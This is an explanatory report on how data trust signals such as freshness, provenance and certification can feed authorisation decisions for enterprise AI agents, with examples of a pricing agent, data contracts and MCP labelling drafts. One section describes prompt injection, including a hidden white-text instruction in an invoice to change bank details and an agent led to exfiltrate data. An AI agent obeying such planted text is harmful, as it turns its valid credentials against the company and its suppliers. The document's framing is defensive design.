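# Trust signals on enterprise data and their use in authorising AI agents

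## Why an agent's permission might depend on its data

Trust signals are machine-readable statements about data that help people or software judge whether to rely on it, such as where a figure came from, when it was last refreshed, and who checked it. Companies have long kept such records for analysts and auditors. Now that companies let AI agents act on their data, software can also use these signals to permit or refuse an agent's action. Some working systems already do this, mainly with coarse labels that separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Rules that make an action depend on how fresh or complete the data is are newer and much less tested.

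### How an agent gets permission

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. An enterprise agent works inside a company and has access to its records and systems. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group, describes one such agent in an accounts-payable department. The agent reads invoices from a document store, extracts the supplier, amount and due date, compares them with purchase orders and proposes payments. It also makes small payments itself, under strict limits.

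A language model on its own only produces text. To pay a supplier, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the operation, the supplier and the sum. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the request. Many agents make tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

Authorisation is the decision whether a given agent may carry out a given action now. It follows authentication, which establishes who is making the request. The Coalition for Secure AI breaks the decision into four elements: the principal (the agent, user or service behind the request), the action, the resource, and conditions such as the time, a risk score or the sensitivity of the data. An agent often acts for a person, and the request then carries both identities and must fall within the permissions of both.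 A policy engine is software that applies written rules to the request and returns a decision. It runs outside the model, so no wording in a prompt can change its rules.

The guide's sample rule lets the invoice agent call the payments service if the agent has the invoice-agent role, the person it acts for is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and the risk score is below 70. None of these conditions concerns the state of the data behind the payment. If a buyer cancelled the purchase order last night but the agent's copy still lists it as open, the payment goes through.

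Access-control technology can accommodate such a condition. The guide to attribute-based access control from NIST, the US standards institute (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), defines authorisation as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against policy. A dataset's age could be an attribute of an object. But the object in the payment rule is the payments service, and the agent read the doubtful data several steps earlier. A policy engine that receives only the payment request has no information about the purchase order.

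NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project with five areas of interest. One is tracking the provenance of prompts and input data to support policy decisions about an agent's actions. Provenance covers where data came from, which is only part of what makes it fit to use. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The project was still at the planning stage in November 2026.

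### A stale price that passes every check

*Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, 2026), by two engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a hypothetical pricing agent whose data source is out of date. The price of Product X rose yesterday from $49.99 to $59.99, but the source has not refreshed, so the agent quotes $49.99 to a customer, who buys. The company misses out on $10 in revenue per unit, a sixth of the new price, or $5,000 on 500 units.

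This case passes all four elements of authorisation. The agent's identity is genuine, its role allows it to quote, it may read the price table, and the conditions are unremarkable. The log will record the agent's action as authorised.

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran argue that a human sales representative would have remembered that the price had changed and paused, and that agents lack this "smell test". They don't measure how often people catch such errors, and plenty of salespeople have quoted from an old price list. The stronger argument is that an agent can repeat the mistake with every customer until the feed refreshes, whereas a representative with an old list makes a few mistakes before a colleague notices.

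A company can sometimes avoid the problem by fixing its data, which is simpler than changing the agent's permissions. This is largely what Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend first. They propose a data contract, a machine-checked specification of what a dataset must look like, which would withhold the price table if no load had succeeded in the past 24 hours. Even in their own example, this does not always prevent a wrong quote. If the table loads at 18:00 on Monday and the price changes at 20:00, an agent quoting at 10:00 on Tuesday will use the old price, because the load is only 16 hours old and still satisfies the contract.

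A tighter limit would catch that case, but several consumers share the table. As the same authors point out, a nightly refresh may be fine for a dashboard and too slow for an agent that quotes to customers. If the company withholds the table from everyone whenever it is more than an hour old, the dashboard goes blank needlessly for most of the day. Whether data is good enough depends on its intended use, and the system has that information at the authorisation step. This is the main argument for letting permission depend on data.

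Alternatively, the system that issues the quote could look up the current price in the live record at that same step and ignore whatever the agent read earlier. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran favour this kind of check for actions such as refunds, and it is probably the better control where a live record exists. Often there is no live record, because the agent may be working from a sales forecast, a policy document or a total computed from six tables. In those cases, statements about the data's age and origin may be the only information a rule can use.

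A company also cannot simply send every action to a person for approval. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity by two of its staff, warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. A signal that flags the few quotes based on old prices would at least give the approver a reason to check those quotes.

### Three questions about the same data

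The most familiar labels on company data, such as "confidential", show only whether an agent may see the data. Data with the right label may still be unsafe for the agent to use, because an outsider could have influenced it or because it may not be accurate and current enough for the intended action. Data can fail any one of these three tests and pass the other two.

Sensitivity concerns who may see which data. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an analytics agent that serves several client organisations and accidentally reuses one client's intermediate data in another's work. This disclosure would be a breach even if the data were accurate, a few hours old and free of outside interference, so a perfect quality rating would not have prevented it. The Coalition's guide also describes a control for such cases: a policy can mark an agent that has handled sensitive data as "tainted" and bar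 it from external services until the mark is cleared. The idea that permission can depend on what an agent has read is therefore already established for secrecy, but how far it extends to correctness is an open question.

Integrity, in the security sense, is the degree to which a company can trust that no unauthorised party has influenced the data. Suppose an agent is supposed to read an invoice that has just arrived from a real supplier. The amount, the due date and every other field the agent needs are correct, but the foot of the page contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to replace the supplier's bank details with new ones. The file is dangerous because someone outside the company chose what else to put in it.

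That hidden sentence is a prompt injection, which is text in data that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as text in one input, and cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. The attacker can type the text into the conversation (direct injection) or place it in a document, email or web page that the agent reads (indirect injection). Ordinary authorisation gives limited protection, since the hijacked agent uses its own valid credentials. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" for the worst case, an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One poisoned document can then make the agent send out any data it can reach. Narrow permissions reduce the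 damage, but Booth and colleagues treat both preventing injections and limiting their damage as open questions, and asked the industry for suggestions on each.

In the stale-price case, only the data's quality fails. The price is not secret, the company owns the table, and nobody has tampered with it. A similar incident has occurred at Amazon. After a series of outages on its retail site, the company stated that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. AI's overall role in the outages is disputed. Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and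 attributed it to user error which its systems had allowed to spread too far. The detail about the wiki is probably sound, because it comes from Amazon, which had reason to play the matter down. It shows that outdated text contributed to an outage through an AI tool, but because an engineer acted on the advice, it does not show an agent causing an outage unaided.

The defences cannot replace one another. A limit on the age of data would not have blocked the poisoned invoice, which was ten minutes old, and a label marking internal sources as trusted would not have blocked the wiki.

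### What companies report about their own data

It is hard to establish how often company data is unfit for agents. One indication comes from *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026), an online survey by Drexel University's LeBow business school and the software company Precisely. In the second half of 2025, it surveyed 505 data and analytics leaders, 350 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain, France and Germany. Their companies had at least 1,000 employees or $250 million in revenue. Of these leaders, 87% considered their data ready for AI (the executive summary gives 88%), while 43% named data readiness as a challenge in aligning AI with business objectives.

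People often overstate the second figure. The survey's own summary calls data readiness the "most significant barrier" for 43% of leaders, and Sadalage and Chandrasekaran repeat the claim. However, between 39% and 43% of respondents chose each of the six challenges listed. Those shares add up to 245%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one. Data readiness was the most common choice, one point ahead of technology infrastructure, but that doesn't mean 43% ranked it first. Still, if all 505 respondents answered both questions, at least 30% called their data ready and also named its readiness as a challenge. Those answers can be consistent, since data may be ready for a pilot project but not for an agent that makes payments.

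In the previous year's survey, only 12% had called their data AI-ready. The report attributes much of the year-on-year change to differences in who responded. Over half of the earlier respondents held non-managerial jobs, but 53% of the responses also came from companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, so the lower figure is not good evidence that people who work with data every day know better than their managers.

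Two less quoted results from the Drexel LeBow and Precisely survey are more relevant to trust signals. Between 57% and 67% of leaders rated their own data high or very high on each of eight properties, including accuracy, completeness and timeliness, so a third or more did not. The obstacle to better data that leaders cited most often, at 29%, was the difficulty of measuring quality, and a company that cannot measure a dataset's quality has no sound basis for rating it.

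Precisely sells data-integrity software and had an interest in these answers. It helped write the questionnaire, and the report ends with pages about its products. Its press release, *Fourth Annual Study Finds AI Confidence Outpaces Readiness*, calls the problem the "Agentic AI Data Integrity Gap", a name that matches what the company offers to fix. The survey is reasonable evidence that many data leaders have doubts about their data, but it did not measure how often an agent acts on a wrong value or what that costs.

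### The order of the work

A company that wants its agents' permissions to take account of data has eight jobs to do, and each depends on the ones before it. For the agent that quotes prices they would look like this:

1. Choose the signals. The time of the last successful load of the price table matters to a quote; the number of blank product descriptions does not.
2. Attach them to the data, so that the load time travels with the price when the agent reads it and is still available when the agent asks to send the quote.
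3. Verify them. A load time is worthless if the agent could have written it, or if a stalled pipeline keeps renewing it.
4. Combine them. A quote may draw on a price loaded two hours ago and an exchange rate from last week, and the company has to decide how old that makes the quote.
5. Write the rule that turns the result into permission, refusal or referral to a person, with limits that suit the action.
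6. Place the check where the agent cannot go round it, for instance between the model and the system that sends quotes.
7. Test it with old prices and planted instructions, counting the bad quotes that get through and also the good ones that it blocks.
8. Run it, with a named person who answers for each signal and who decides what happens on the morning the price feed fails and every quote stops.

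## Choosing which signals to record

A company could record dozens of facts about every dataset its agents read. The table compares nine common candidates, mostly with examples from the pricing agent. Lineage is the upstream data a value was computed from, and an open incident is a reported fault that nobody has fixed.

| Signal | How to measure it | Usual issuer | When it goes out of date | An error it can reveal | An error it cannot reveal |
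|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and author | Record the system, supplier or person that produced the data | Loading job or supplier | When the supplier or owner changes | A price copied from a reseller's site | A typing mistake by the right author |
| Lineage | Trace the tables and code behind a value | Pipeline or data catalogue | When the pipeline's code changes | A total that depends on a broken table | A wrong formula applied to sound tables |
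| Freshness | Time since the last successful load | Loading job | Continuously | A stalled feed | A successful load of old prices |
| Completeness | Share of expected rows and fields present | Checking tool | At the next load | 300 of 1,000 products missing | A wrong value in a filled field |
| Validity | Share of values that obey format and range rules | Checking tool | At the next load | A negative price | $49.99 in place of $59.99 |
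| Consistency | Comparison with related fields or tables | Checking tool | When either side changes | An invoice total that differs from the sum of its lines | Two copies with the same mistake |
| Open incidents | Unresolved fault reports linked to the dataset | Data team, users or monitoring software | Within minutes | A fault somebody has reported | A fault nobody has noticed |
| Certification | A named reviewer approves the data for a stated use | Data owner or governance team | When the data or its use changes | An agent's use of a draft table | A fault that arose after the review |
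| Human endorsement | A user marks the data as useful | Any user with permission | Unpredictably, since nobody has a duty to withdraw it | A choice of the table that colleagues avoid | A popular table that is wrong |

Most of these signals give only indirect evidence of whether a value is right. A consistency check against the system where managers set prices could show whether a price should be $49.99 or $59.99. The other eight signals can at best reveal a problem in related data or processes.

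### What the quality standards define

The table has no row for accuracy, although accuracy is what people usually mean by good data. It comes first in ISO/IEC 25012, a data quality model that ISO (2008), the international standards body, reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The model has fifteen characteristics. Three depend on the computer system (availability, portability and recoverability), seven involve both the system and the data, and five belong to the data itself. Cooper, in *Mind the Gap*, sets out those five:

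- Accuracy is the degree to which data correctly represents the true value of what it describes.
- Completeness is the degree to which all the expected fields and related records have values.
- Consistency is freedom from contradiction, within the data and with other data.
- Credibility is the degree to which users regard the data as true and believable, including its stated origin.
- Currentness is the degree to which data is of the right age.

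Each definition contains the phrase "in a specific context of use". A table's currentness can therefore be judged only for a particular use, such as a quote or a monthly report. A label reading "quality: 92%" omits the use, so readers can't tell what the number means.

Measuring a record's accuracy directly requires the true value, and an agent that had the true value would not need the record. Companies can instead measure accuracy on a sample. If staff check 200 of 10,000 warehouse records by counting the stock and find six wrong, the error rate is about 3%, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. That rate describes the whole table on the day of the count, so an agent cannot use it to tell whether this morning's record for Product X is wrong.

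Completeness can also be misleading. Cooper describes a company with four customer systems, each holding part of the information about its customers. A feed from one of them can be complete relative to that system and still cover only part of the customer base. The Open Data Contract Standard, a common format for data contracts, avoids this confusion by separating completeness from coverage. According to *Define your Quality Rules*, completeness in the standard means that the expected records and values are present, while coverage means that the data includes the whole population it is supposed to describe.

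Dimension names vary too much to serve as signals alone. Cooper matches ISO's credibility with what other models call validity. The contract standard has no validity dimension and uses "conformity" for what the table calls validity, which is agreement with a format and a set of allowed values. IBM's *Data quality dimensions* lists validity and conformity separately. A rule that requires "validity: pass" could mean different things in two departments, so a signal should name the check behind it, such as "currency is USD, EUR or GBP".

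A newer standard, ISO/IEC 5259-2 (ISO, 2024), adapts the model to analytics and machine learning. It keeps every characteristic except confidentiality and adds nine, including balance, diversity and representativeness. Those three matter when a company trains or evaluates a model on the data, but they are of little use to an agent looking up one price. Neither standard treats lineage as a separate characteristic. The closest characteristic in ISO/IEC 25012 is traceability, which covers who has had access to a value and how the value has changed. Cooper recommends adding the movement of data between systems.

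### A data contract for product prices

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran give a full example of a contract in the Open Data Contract Standard. It covers a table with four required columns: a unique product identifier, a price, a currency code and the time at which the row arrived. Three rules go beyond the structure of the table:

1. A database query finds the lowest price in the table, which must be greater than zero.
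2. A second query counts the rows whose currency is not USD, EUR or GBP, and the count must be zero.
3. A service level sets a limit of 24 hours on the arrival time.

Suppose a load of 1,000 products includes one price of −5.00 and one price in yen. The lowest price is −5.00 and the count of foreign currencies is one, so the table fails both queries. The first query returns only a minimum, so it does not identify the bad row. A company that wants to hold back one product and keep selling the other 999 needs to check each row.

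The old price of $49.99 passes both queries because it is positive and in dollars. A price of $4,999, caused by a missing decimal point, and a price in euros with a dollar code would also pass. A load that loses 300 of the 1,000 products passes too, because the contract has no rule on the number of rows. Adding a minimum row count and a limit on how far a price may change in a day without approval would catch the worst of these errors.

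The third rule may miss old data because the example writes it as a limit on "latency". Bitol, the project that maintains the standard, defines latency as the maximum time from the generation of data to its availability. A price that reached the table in an hour and then sat there for three days has a latency of one hour, even though it is three days old. The software may also not enforce the limit. The Data Contract CLI, a command-line tool that tests data against contracts, checks freshness and retention limits, but its guide, *Define your Service Levels*, notes that some other service-level properties are documentation only. A team that copies the example should first run the test on a table that is deliberately three days old to see whether it fails.

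Somebody also has to schedule the test. Under version 3.1.0 of the standard, a contract can include a schedule for its service-level checks, but the pricing example has none. Support in commercial catalogues is still immature in places. IBM's *Ensuring data quality through data contracts* describes contract checks in one of the company's data products as a technology preview, not yet supported for production use.

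### When the clock should start

Sadalage and Chandrasekaran recommend measuring freshness from the table's last successful load rather than from the last price change. Suppose the price of Product X changes every six weeks. A 24-hour limit measured from the last change would fail the product on 41 days out of 42, even though its price was correct throughout. The company might loosen the limit to 60 days to stop the false alarms, but then a feed that broke just after a price change could go unnoticed for two months. A working job updates the load time every night even when no price has changed, so a 24-hour limit measured from the last load detects a broken feed without flagging unchanged prices.

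The arrival time in the pricing contract only works this way if the job rewrites the whole table. Many jobs write only the rows that have changed, so the arrival time again records only the last change. A checking tool that looks only for the newest time in the column can make the opposite error and pass a table in which the job refreshed one row and then crashed. It is safer for the job to write a single record at the end of a complete run and for the freshness check to read that record.

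Even a correct load time can make data look newer than it is. Cooper gives the example of a toll reader that registers each car instantly, while the system behind it may collect events all day before processing them. If that system delivers data every 24 hours and the company lets agents use data for up to 24 hours after loading, an agent can act on an event that is almost 48 hours old. The AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification*, written for a catalogue of open datasets, has separate fields for the date a dataset was compiled and the period in which its data arose. An agent that depends on when events happened needs that period as well as the load time.

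### Provenance fields and the OASIS draft

Companies that buy or exchange data have tried to agree on a common set of provenance fields. In November 2023, the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large businesses, proposed eight standards developed by experts from 19 organisations, according to CMSWire's *Nothing Is Standard About Standards*. OASIS (2025), an open standards organisation, announced a technical committee to turn them into a formal standard, with Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft among the supporters. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the committee's draft of 7 May to public review until 12 June. Because the standard is still a draft, a company that adopts its fields now should expect some to change.

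Bobbit, co-chair of the OASIS committee, describes the eight areas in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*. Source and lineage cover where the data originated and what has happened to it since. Recency covers when it was generated, and data type covers what kind of data it is and how it was generated. Legal rights, privacy and protection, intended use, and restrictions set conditions on its use. The baseline fields beneath these areas include a unique identifier, the issuer, creation and issue dates, storage locations and licence terms.

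None of the eight areas measures accuracy or completeness, although OASIS presents the schema as a way to track quality too. A dataset can have every field in the schema filled in and still contain wrong prices. The fields on use matter for agents. If a supplier licenses market data for internal analysis only, an agent that puts those figures in a customer's quote breaks the licence, even if the figures are up to date.

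IBM, which helped to write the Data & Trust Alliance's data provenance standards, also ran the main published trial of them. *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that reviews of new datasets became faster, but gives no figures and acknowledges that other changes made at the same time contributed. IBM's recommendation on anonymisation is more useful than that result. The draft it tested had a field for whether a dataset was anonymised, which people could answer correctly only if they knew several legal definitions. IBM proposed asking for the name of the privacy tool instead. A person filling in a form can usually report which tool ran, and a specialist can decide later whether that amounts to anonymisation. For the same reason, "loaded at 02:10" is a better signal than "up to date".

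### Lineage that software has inferred

Lineage is most useful when something upstream breaks, because it shows which other datasets and answers depend on the broken table. It has to refer to particular versions of the data. *PROV-DM*, a provenance model from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of a daily weather report whose data changes each day. Similarly, "computed from the price table" doesn't identify the data used if the table changes every night. The AI Alliance's specification requires each derived dataset to have a new identifier and to refer to all the datasets upstream of it.

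Software often has to guess part of this record. In *Agent Fabric Context Catalog and the Future of AI Governance*, Sharma describes how Salesforce builds a lineage graph, a map whose edges each link two items, such as an interface and the dataset it reads. When an interface runs on Salesforce's MuleSoft platform and reads a dataset in Salesforce's Informatica catalogue, the configuration names the data source, so the system can record the edge as observed. An outside company's interface exposes no such configuration, so the system infers the edge from similarities in meaning, labels it as inferred and gives it a confidence score. A person approves, rejects or corrects any inferred edge that scores below a threshold, and the corrections help with later guesses.

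Keeping observed and inferred edges apart is sensible, but Sharma gives no figures for how often the inferred ones are right. A score of 0.9 is useful only if about nine in ten edges with that score are real, which a company could test by having people review a hundred of them. The score also applies only to the edge itself, so a correctly inferred edge can still lead to a table full of errors.

Inferred lineage is more useful for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out. An edge with a score of 0.6 between a forecast and a table with an open incident may be reason enough to ask a person before acting on the forecast. The absence of an edge to that table is much weaker evidence that the forecast is safe, because the software may have missed the connection. Even an observed edge shows only which data an interface can reach, not which data an agent used on a particular call. Salesforce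 establishes the latter by adding an identifier to each request and following it from system to system.

### Certified tables and catalogue flags

Many companies already sort their data into three tiers, which Databricks popularised as the medallion architecture. Bronze holds raw data as it arrived, so that staff can audit it or rebuild from it. Silver holds data after jobs have removed duplicates and applied the data contracts. Gold holds certified data, with governed access and agreed definitions of measures such as revenue. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran argue that agents should read only gold or above and leave the lower tiers to people investigating faults.

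This rule is easy to apply because ordinary read permissions can enforce it without new software. It is also coarse, since a price table in the gold tier has the same status whether it loaded ten minutes or 23 hours ago. The tier is reliable only if someone keeps running the checks, because a table that passed them in March remains in the gold area in June even if nobody runs them anymore.

The same paper proposes a further tier above gold, "Adaptive Gold", in which agents notice which data they often combine and build new datasets from it. It describes this as an extrapolation from systems such as Apple's, where agents scan a data catalogue, flag gaps and propose updates to its descriptions. Treating agent-built tables as equal to gold would weaken the signal, because certification means that a named person or team has approved data for a stated use. Nobody has approved a table that an agent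 has just built from two certified ones, and the agent might have joined them on the wrong column. Such a table needs its own label until somebody reviews it.

The flags in data catalogues, the searchable inventories in which companies describe their datasets, differ in similar ways. In Microsoft's Fabric platform, anyone who can edit an item may mark it as promoted, but only reviewers authorised by an administrator may certify it. Alation's catalogue lets people attach an endorsement, a warning or a deprecation, the last of which means that others should stop using the data. DataHub, an open-source catalogue, also derives a health status from failed checks and open incidents. A computed status can change within minutes of a failure, whereas a certified badge stays until a person removes it.

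A promoted flag is weak evidence for authorisation because the table's own author may have set it. Certification is stronger if the record includes the reviewer, the approved use and an expiry date. Deprecation may be the most useful flag for an agent. The owner can set it with one click, and the agent should almost always respond by stopping and finding the replacement, whatever the task.

### Documents split into chunks

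Much of what agents read is text, which cannot be checked with a rule such as "price above zero". To make documents searchable, software typically cuts them into passages called chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An index stores the embeddings. When the agent asks a question, the software retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding.

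Sadalage and Chandrasekaran apply the contract to the metadata around the text instead of the text itself. Every chunk must carry its source, version, timestamp and access scope (who may read it), and the index rejects any chunk that lacks one of them. Checks on the text itself are cruder and can catch empty or cut-off chunks, near-duplicate documents and garbled output from failed scans, but not false sentences that are well written.

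Freshness can again be measured from either of two times, and the paper uses the last successful rebuild of the index against its sources. This reveals a silent failure of the indexing job even if no document appears to have changed. The paper treats this measure as enough to catch both a stopped job and an updated document that has not reached the index. As with the price table, though, a limit on the index's age misses a change made soon after the last rebuild, so an agent may retrieve version 6 of a refund policy hours after the company has published version 7. Comparing the chunk's version with the current version in the document store would catch the mistake, so there is good reason to record the version separately.

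A fresh index can also contain old advice. If a company rebuilds its index every night, a wiki page like the one behind the Amazon outage gets a new index time every morning, even if nobody has corrected it for three years. Only a date on which a responsible person last confirmed the page would reveal the problem. Human endorsement is therefore more valuable for text than for a price table, where automated checks can catch more of the errors.

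RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, lists other ways to score documents, including citation counts, the author's institution and how well a passage fits the topic. Topical fit helps a search engine choose between passages, but an obsolete refund policy fits a question about refunds as well as the current one. The metadata also can't show what context a chunk lost when the document was split. A chunk stating that customers can get refunds within 60 days may have perfect metadata, even though the next chunk, which the agent never retrieved, limits those refunds to business customers.

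### A rule for choosing

A company should record a signal only if it could change a decision. Before adding a field, staff can write down which value would make the agent act differently and what it would do instead. If nobody can specify both, the field only adds work and another thing that can go wrong.

Whether a signal is worth using depends on the stakes as well as on its accuracy. Suppose the pricing agent sends 1,000 one-unit quotes a day, 20 of them with an old price that is $10 too low, for a loss of $200. A freshness limit flags 50 quotes, including 18 of the 20, and checking and correcting each one takes $2 worth of a person's time. The checks cost $100 and save $180, so the limit is worth having. If the old price were only $1 too low, the checks would still cost $100 but save only $18, and the company would do better to let the quotes go out, even though the signal is just as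 accurate.

A signal that never varies also fails the test. If the agent can read only gold tables, a "gold" label on every price adds nothing to the payment or quoting rule, because the read permission already excludes all other tables. Endorsements also fail for the pricing agent, because no manager would block a quote just because a table had few endorsements.

If a team later discovers that last night's load was wrong, it needs to know which quotes used that load so it can decide which customers to contact. For the pricing agent, four signals are worth recording: the time of the last successful load, the results of the named price and currency checks, any open incident on the table, and an identifier for the load each price came from.

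## Attaching signals to data and passing them to an agent

The pricing agent's four signals help only if they reach the software that decides on the quote. A signal can get lost when the price leaves its table, passes through an MCP server or enters the model's input. The risk depends on how much data the signal describes and how the company has attached it.

### How much data one signal should cover

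Suppose the nightly job refreshes 999 of 1,000 prices and skips Product X, whose price is now three days old. A freshness rating for the whole table comes to 99.9%, well above the 90% threshold that Sadalage and Chandrasekaran suggest for pricing. If Product X accounts for 200 of the day's 1,000 quotes, a fifth of the quotes use an old price. Weighting the rating by sales would lower it to 80%. A signal on each row would identify the affected quotes, which neither table-wide rating can do.

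| Signal attached to | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | One record per load | A fault in a few rows |
| Column | One record per field, revised when the table's structure changes | A bad value in a generally sound column |
| Row | An extra field in every row | Differences between fields in the same row |
| Document | One record per version | One outdated or planted paragraph |
| Chunk | Metadata copied onto every passage | A condition stated in the next passage |
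| Single tool result | Extra work on every call | Differences between items in the result |

Row-level signals don't have to take much space. Rows from the same load share a load time and a set of check results, so each row only needs the load's identifier. The company can also remove bad rows instead of labelling them. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran call this the quarantine pattern, in which data that fails its contract goes to a holding area for a person to review, and the agent replies that it has no current price.

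Trust labels need to apply to individual columns when different people write different fields. For example, managers may set a product's price while outside suppliers write its description. If the whole row is labelled "trusted", an instruction planted in the description is labelled "trusted" too.

GitHub's MCP server puts a single label on each result it returns. According to the label documentation on pkg.go.dev, a search that matches 29 public repositories and one private one gets the label "private". All the items enter the model's input together, and the model can copy text from any of them into its output, so a "public" label on one item would be misleading. According to the documentation, separate labels would become useful if software could send individual items to different places.

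FIDES, an experimental feature of the Agent Framework toolkit that Microsoft (2026) announced in May, can handle the items in a result separately. Microsoft's guide recommends labelling each item, because the framework can replace an untrusted item with a reference before the main model reads the result. A second model, which has no tools, can then summarise the hidden text. Labelling each item is worth the effort only where software can act on the labels separately.

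Quality signals partly avoid this difficulty. A quote names its product, so the quoting system can check when that product's row was loaded, even if the model has read fifty others. It should also compare the quoted amount with the price in that row, in case the model has used a neighbouring row's price.

### Keeping a signal with its data

The simplest arrangement is to leave the data unchanged and store its signals in a catalogue under an identifier. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents a tool of this kind for BigQuery, a data warehouse. The agent supplies a project and a dataset identifier and receives the dataset's metadata. The data team has one entry to maintain, and if it opens an incident, the next lookup shows it. If someone exports the table to a spreadsheet, however, an agent can't look up the signals for the new file because the catalogue has no entry for it.

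Caching (keeping a copy for reuse) causes a less visible error. Suppose the price table loads at 02:00 every night. An agent reads a price at 09:00 on Monday, caches it and uses it at 10:00 on Tuesday. A lookup under the table's name returns Tuesday's load, which is eight hours old, so the price passes a 24-hour limit, but the cached price came from Monday's load and is 32 hours old. To avoid this, the agent's software should look up the load that the price came from instead of the table.

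Alternatively, the company can store the metadata with the data, as extra columns in a table, fields on a chunk or a block in a tool's response. A cached price then keeps its own load time, which should be a clock time because a label reading "two hours old" is wrong an hour later. A cached label reading "no open incidents" also becomes out of date when somebody reports a fault. Caching may become more common, because the July 2026 revision of MCP made its traffic easier to cache, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

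Metadata stored this way reaches the agent only if every piece of software in between passes it on. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's forum, a developer described ChatGPT removing the metadata block from tool results before forwarding them to a widget, the small interface that an app displays in the chat. The price would still have arrived, but without its metadata. A company should therefore send a labelled record down the whole path and check whether the label is still attached at the end.

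Cryptographic binding ties a signal to its data more tightly. The issuer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact data, and signs the hash and the signal together as one statement. Anyone can then copy the file and the signed statement to another system and check that they belong together. However, the check fails if legitimate software rounds a number, converts the file to another format or picks one row out of 1,000. Agents usually read extracts, so the company has to sign each row or have the server check the whole file and confirm that the extract came from it. A signature also can't prevent someone from deleting the statement, and it stays valid after the data goes out of date, as when an agent reads Monday's price list on Friday.

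*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed signing every MCP message, protecting tool definitions and preventing the replay of old messages. It was an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and was due to expire on 14 September 2026. A signature would show that a response had not changed since the server signed it, but it would not cover a price in that response once the model had copied it into a quote.

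For the pricing agent, a mixture of methods is probably best. The load identifier and load time can sit beside each price, and the quoting system can look up incidents under that identifier just before it sends the quote. Binding is worth the effort mainly for files that pass between organisations, such as a price list from a supplier.

### The hints and metadata that MCP carries

In MCP, a server offers tools, and a client, the software around the agent, asks for a list of them. Since March 2025, each entry in the list can include four hints about how the tool behaves:

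- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing (default: false).
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may delete or overwrite data (default: true).
- `idempotentHint`: repeating the call has no further effect (default: false).
- `openWorldHint`: the tool reaches outside systems (default: true).

A client that follows the defaults assumes that a tool without hints may destroy data, is unsafe to call twice and may return text from strangers. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025), a guide updated in October 2026, reports that the July 2026 revision kept the same hints and defaults. Most of the clients Nuri checked use the hints, mainly to run read-only tools without asking the user.

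Microsoft's code editor VS Code doesn't follow the cautious defaults. It offers a review of an outside tool's results only if `openWorldHint` is explicitly true. Nuri also describes a problem in version 1 of MCP's Python toolkit. If a developer writes `open_world_hint` instead of `openWorldHint`, the toolkit accepts it without an error but sends a name that clients don't recognise, so VS Code would not offer the review.

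These hints describe tools, so they can't show whether a price is old. `openWorldHint` comes closest to describing data. In *Add open world hints for tools*, omgitsads at GitHub proposed setting it on tools that return user-written text, so that clients could warn people about that text. But developers disagree about what counts as open-world. Nuri marks as open-world a tool that reads a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines running a company's software. Under OpenAI's plugin guidance, external hosting alone does not make a private workspace open-world.

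Companies can put other signals in the `_meta` field, which accepts metadata of their own design. The Model Context Protocol (2025) schema reserves some key names for the protocol and lets other keys begin with a dotted prefix, as in `com.example/my-field`, which keeps one company's fields from colliding with another's. The schema also lets an individual content block, such as an image, have its own `_meta`, so companies can label single items. Off-the-shelf clients ignore keys they don't support, so the field is most useful to a company that runs both the server and the client.

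GitHub sends its labels this way. *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) added them in May 2026 to the tool that reads files, for users who had switched on an experimental mode. Files from public repositories are labelled "untrusted", since anyone can propose changes to them, and those from private repositories are labelled "trusted", since only collaborators can change them. A collaborator can still paste in text from a stranger, so the label shows who could have written to the file but gives little information about where the text came from. The same change described the label as "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet".

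### SEP-1913, a draft for labelling results

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed a common set of labels for results. The proposal is SEP-1913, where SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal. Morrow, posting as SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, summarised the aim as letting clients and servers "track, propagate, and enforce trust boundaries on data". The draft has five fields for results:

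- `sensitiveHint` gives the data's level of sensitivity.
- `privateHint` marks private data.
- `openWorldHint` marks data from an outside source.
- `maliciousActivityHint` marks suspected malice.
- `attribution` records where the data came from.

Requests could also carry labels indicating what kind of data the agent had already handled, for the server to use. Individual items in a mixed result, such as a page of search results, could have their own labels. The draft's rules for carrying labels through a session allow sensitivity to rise but never fall.

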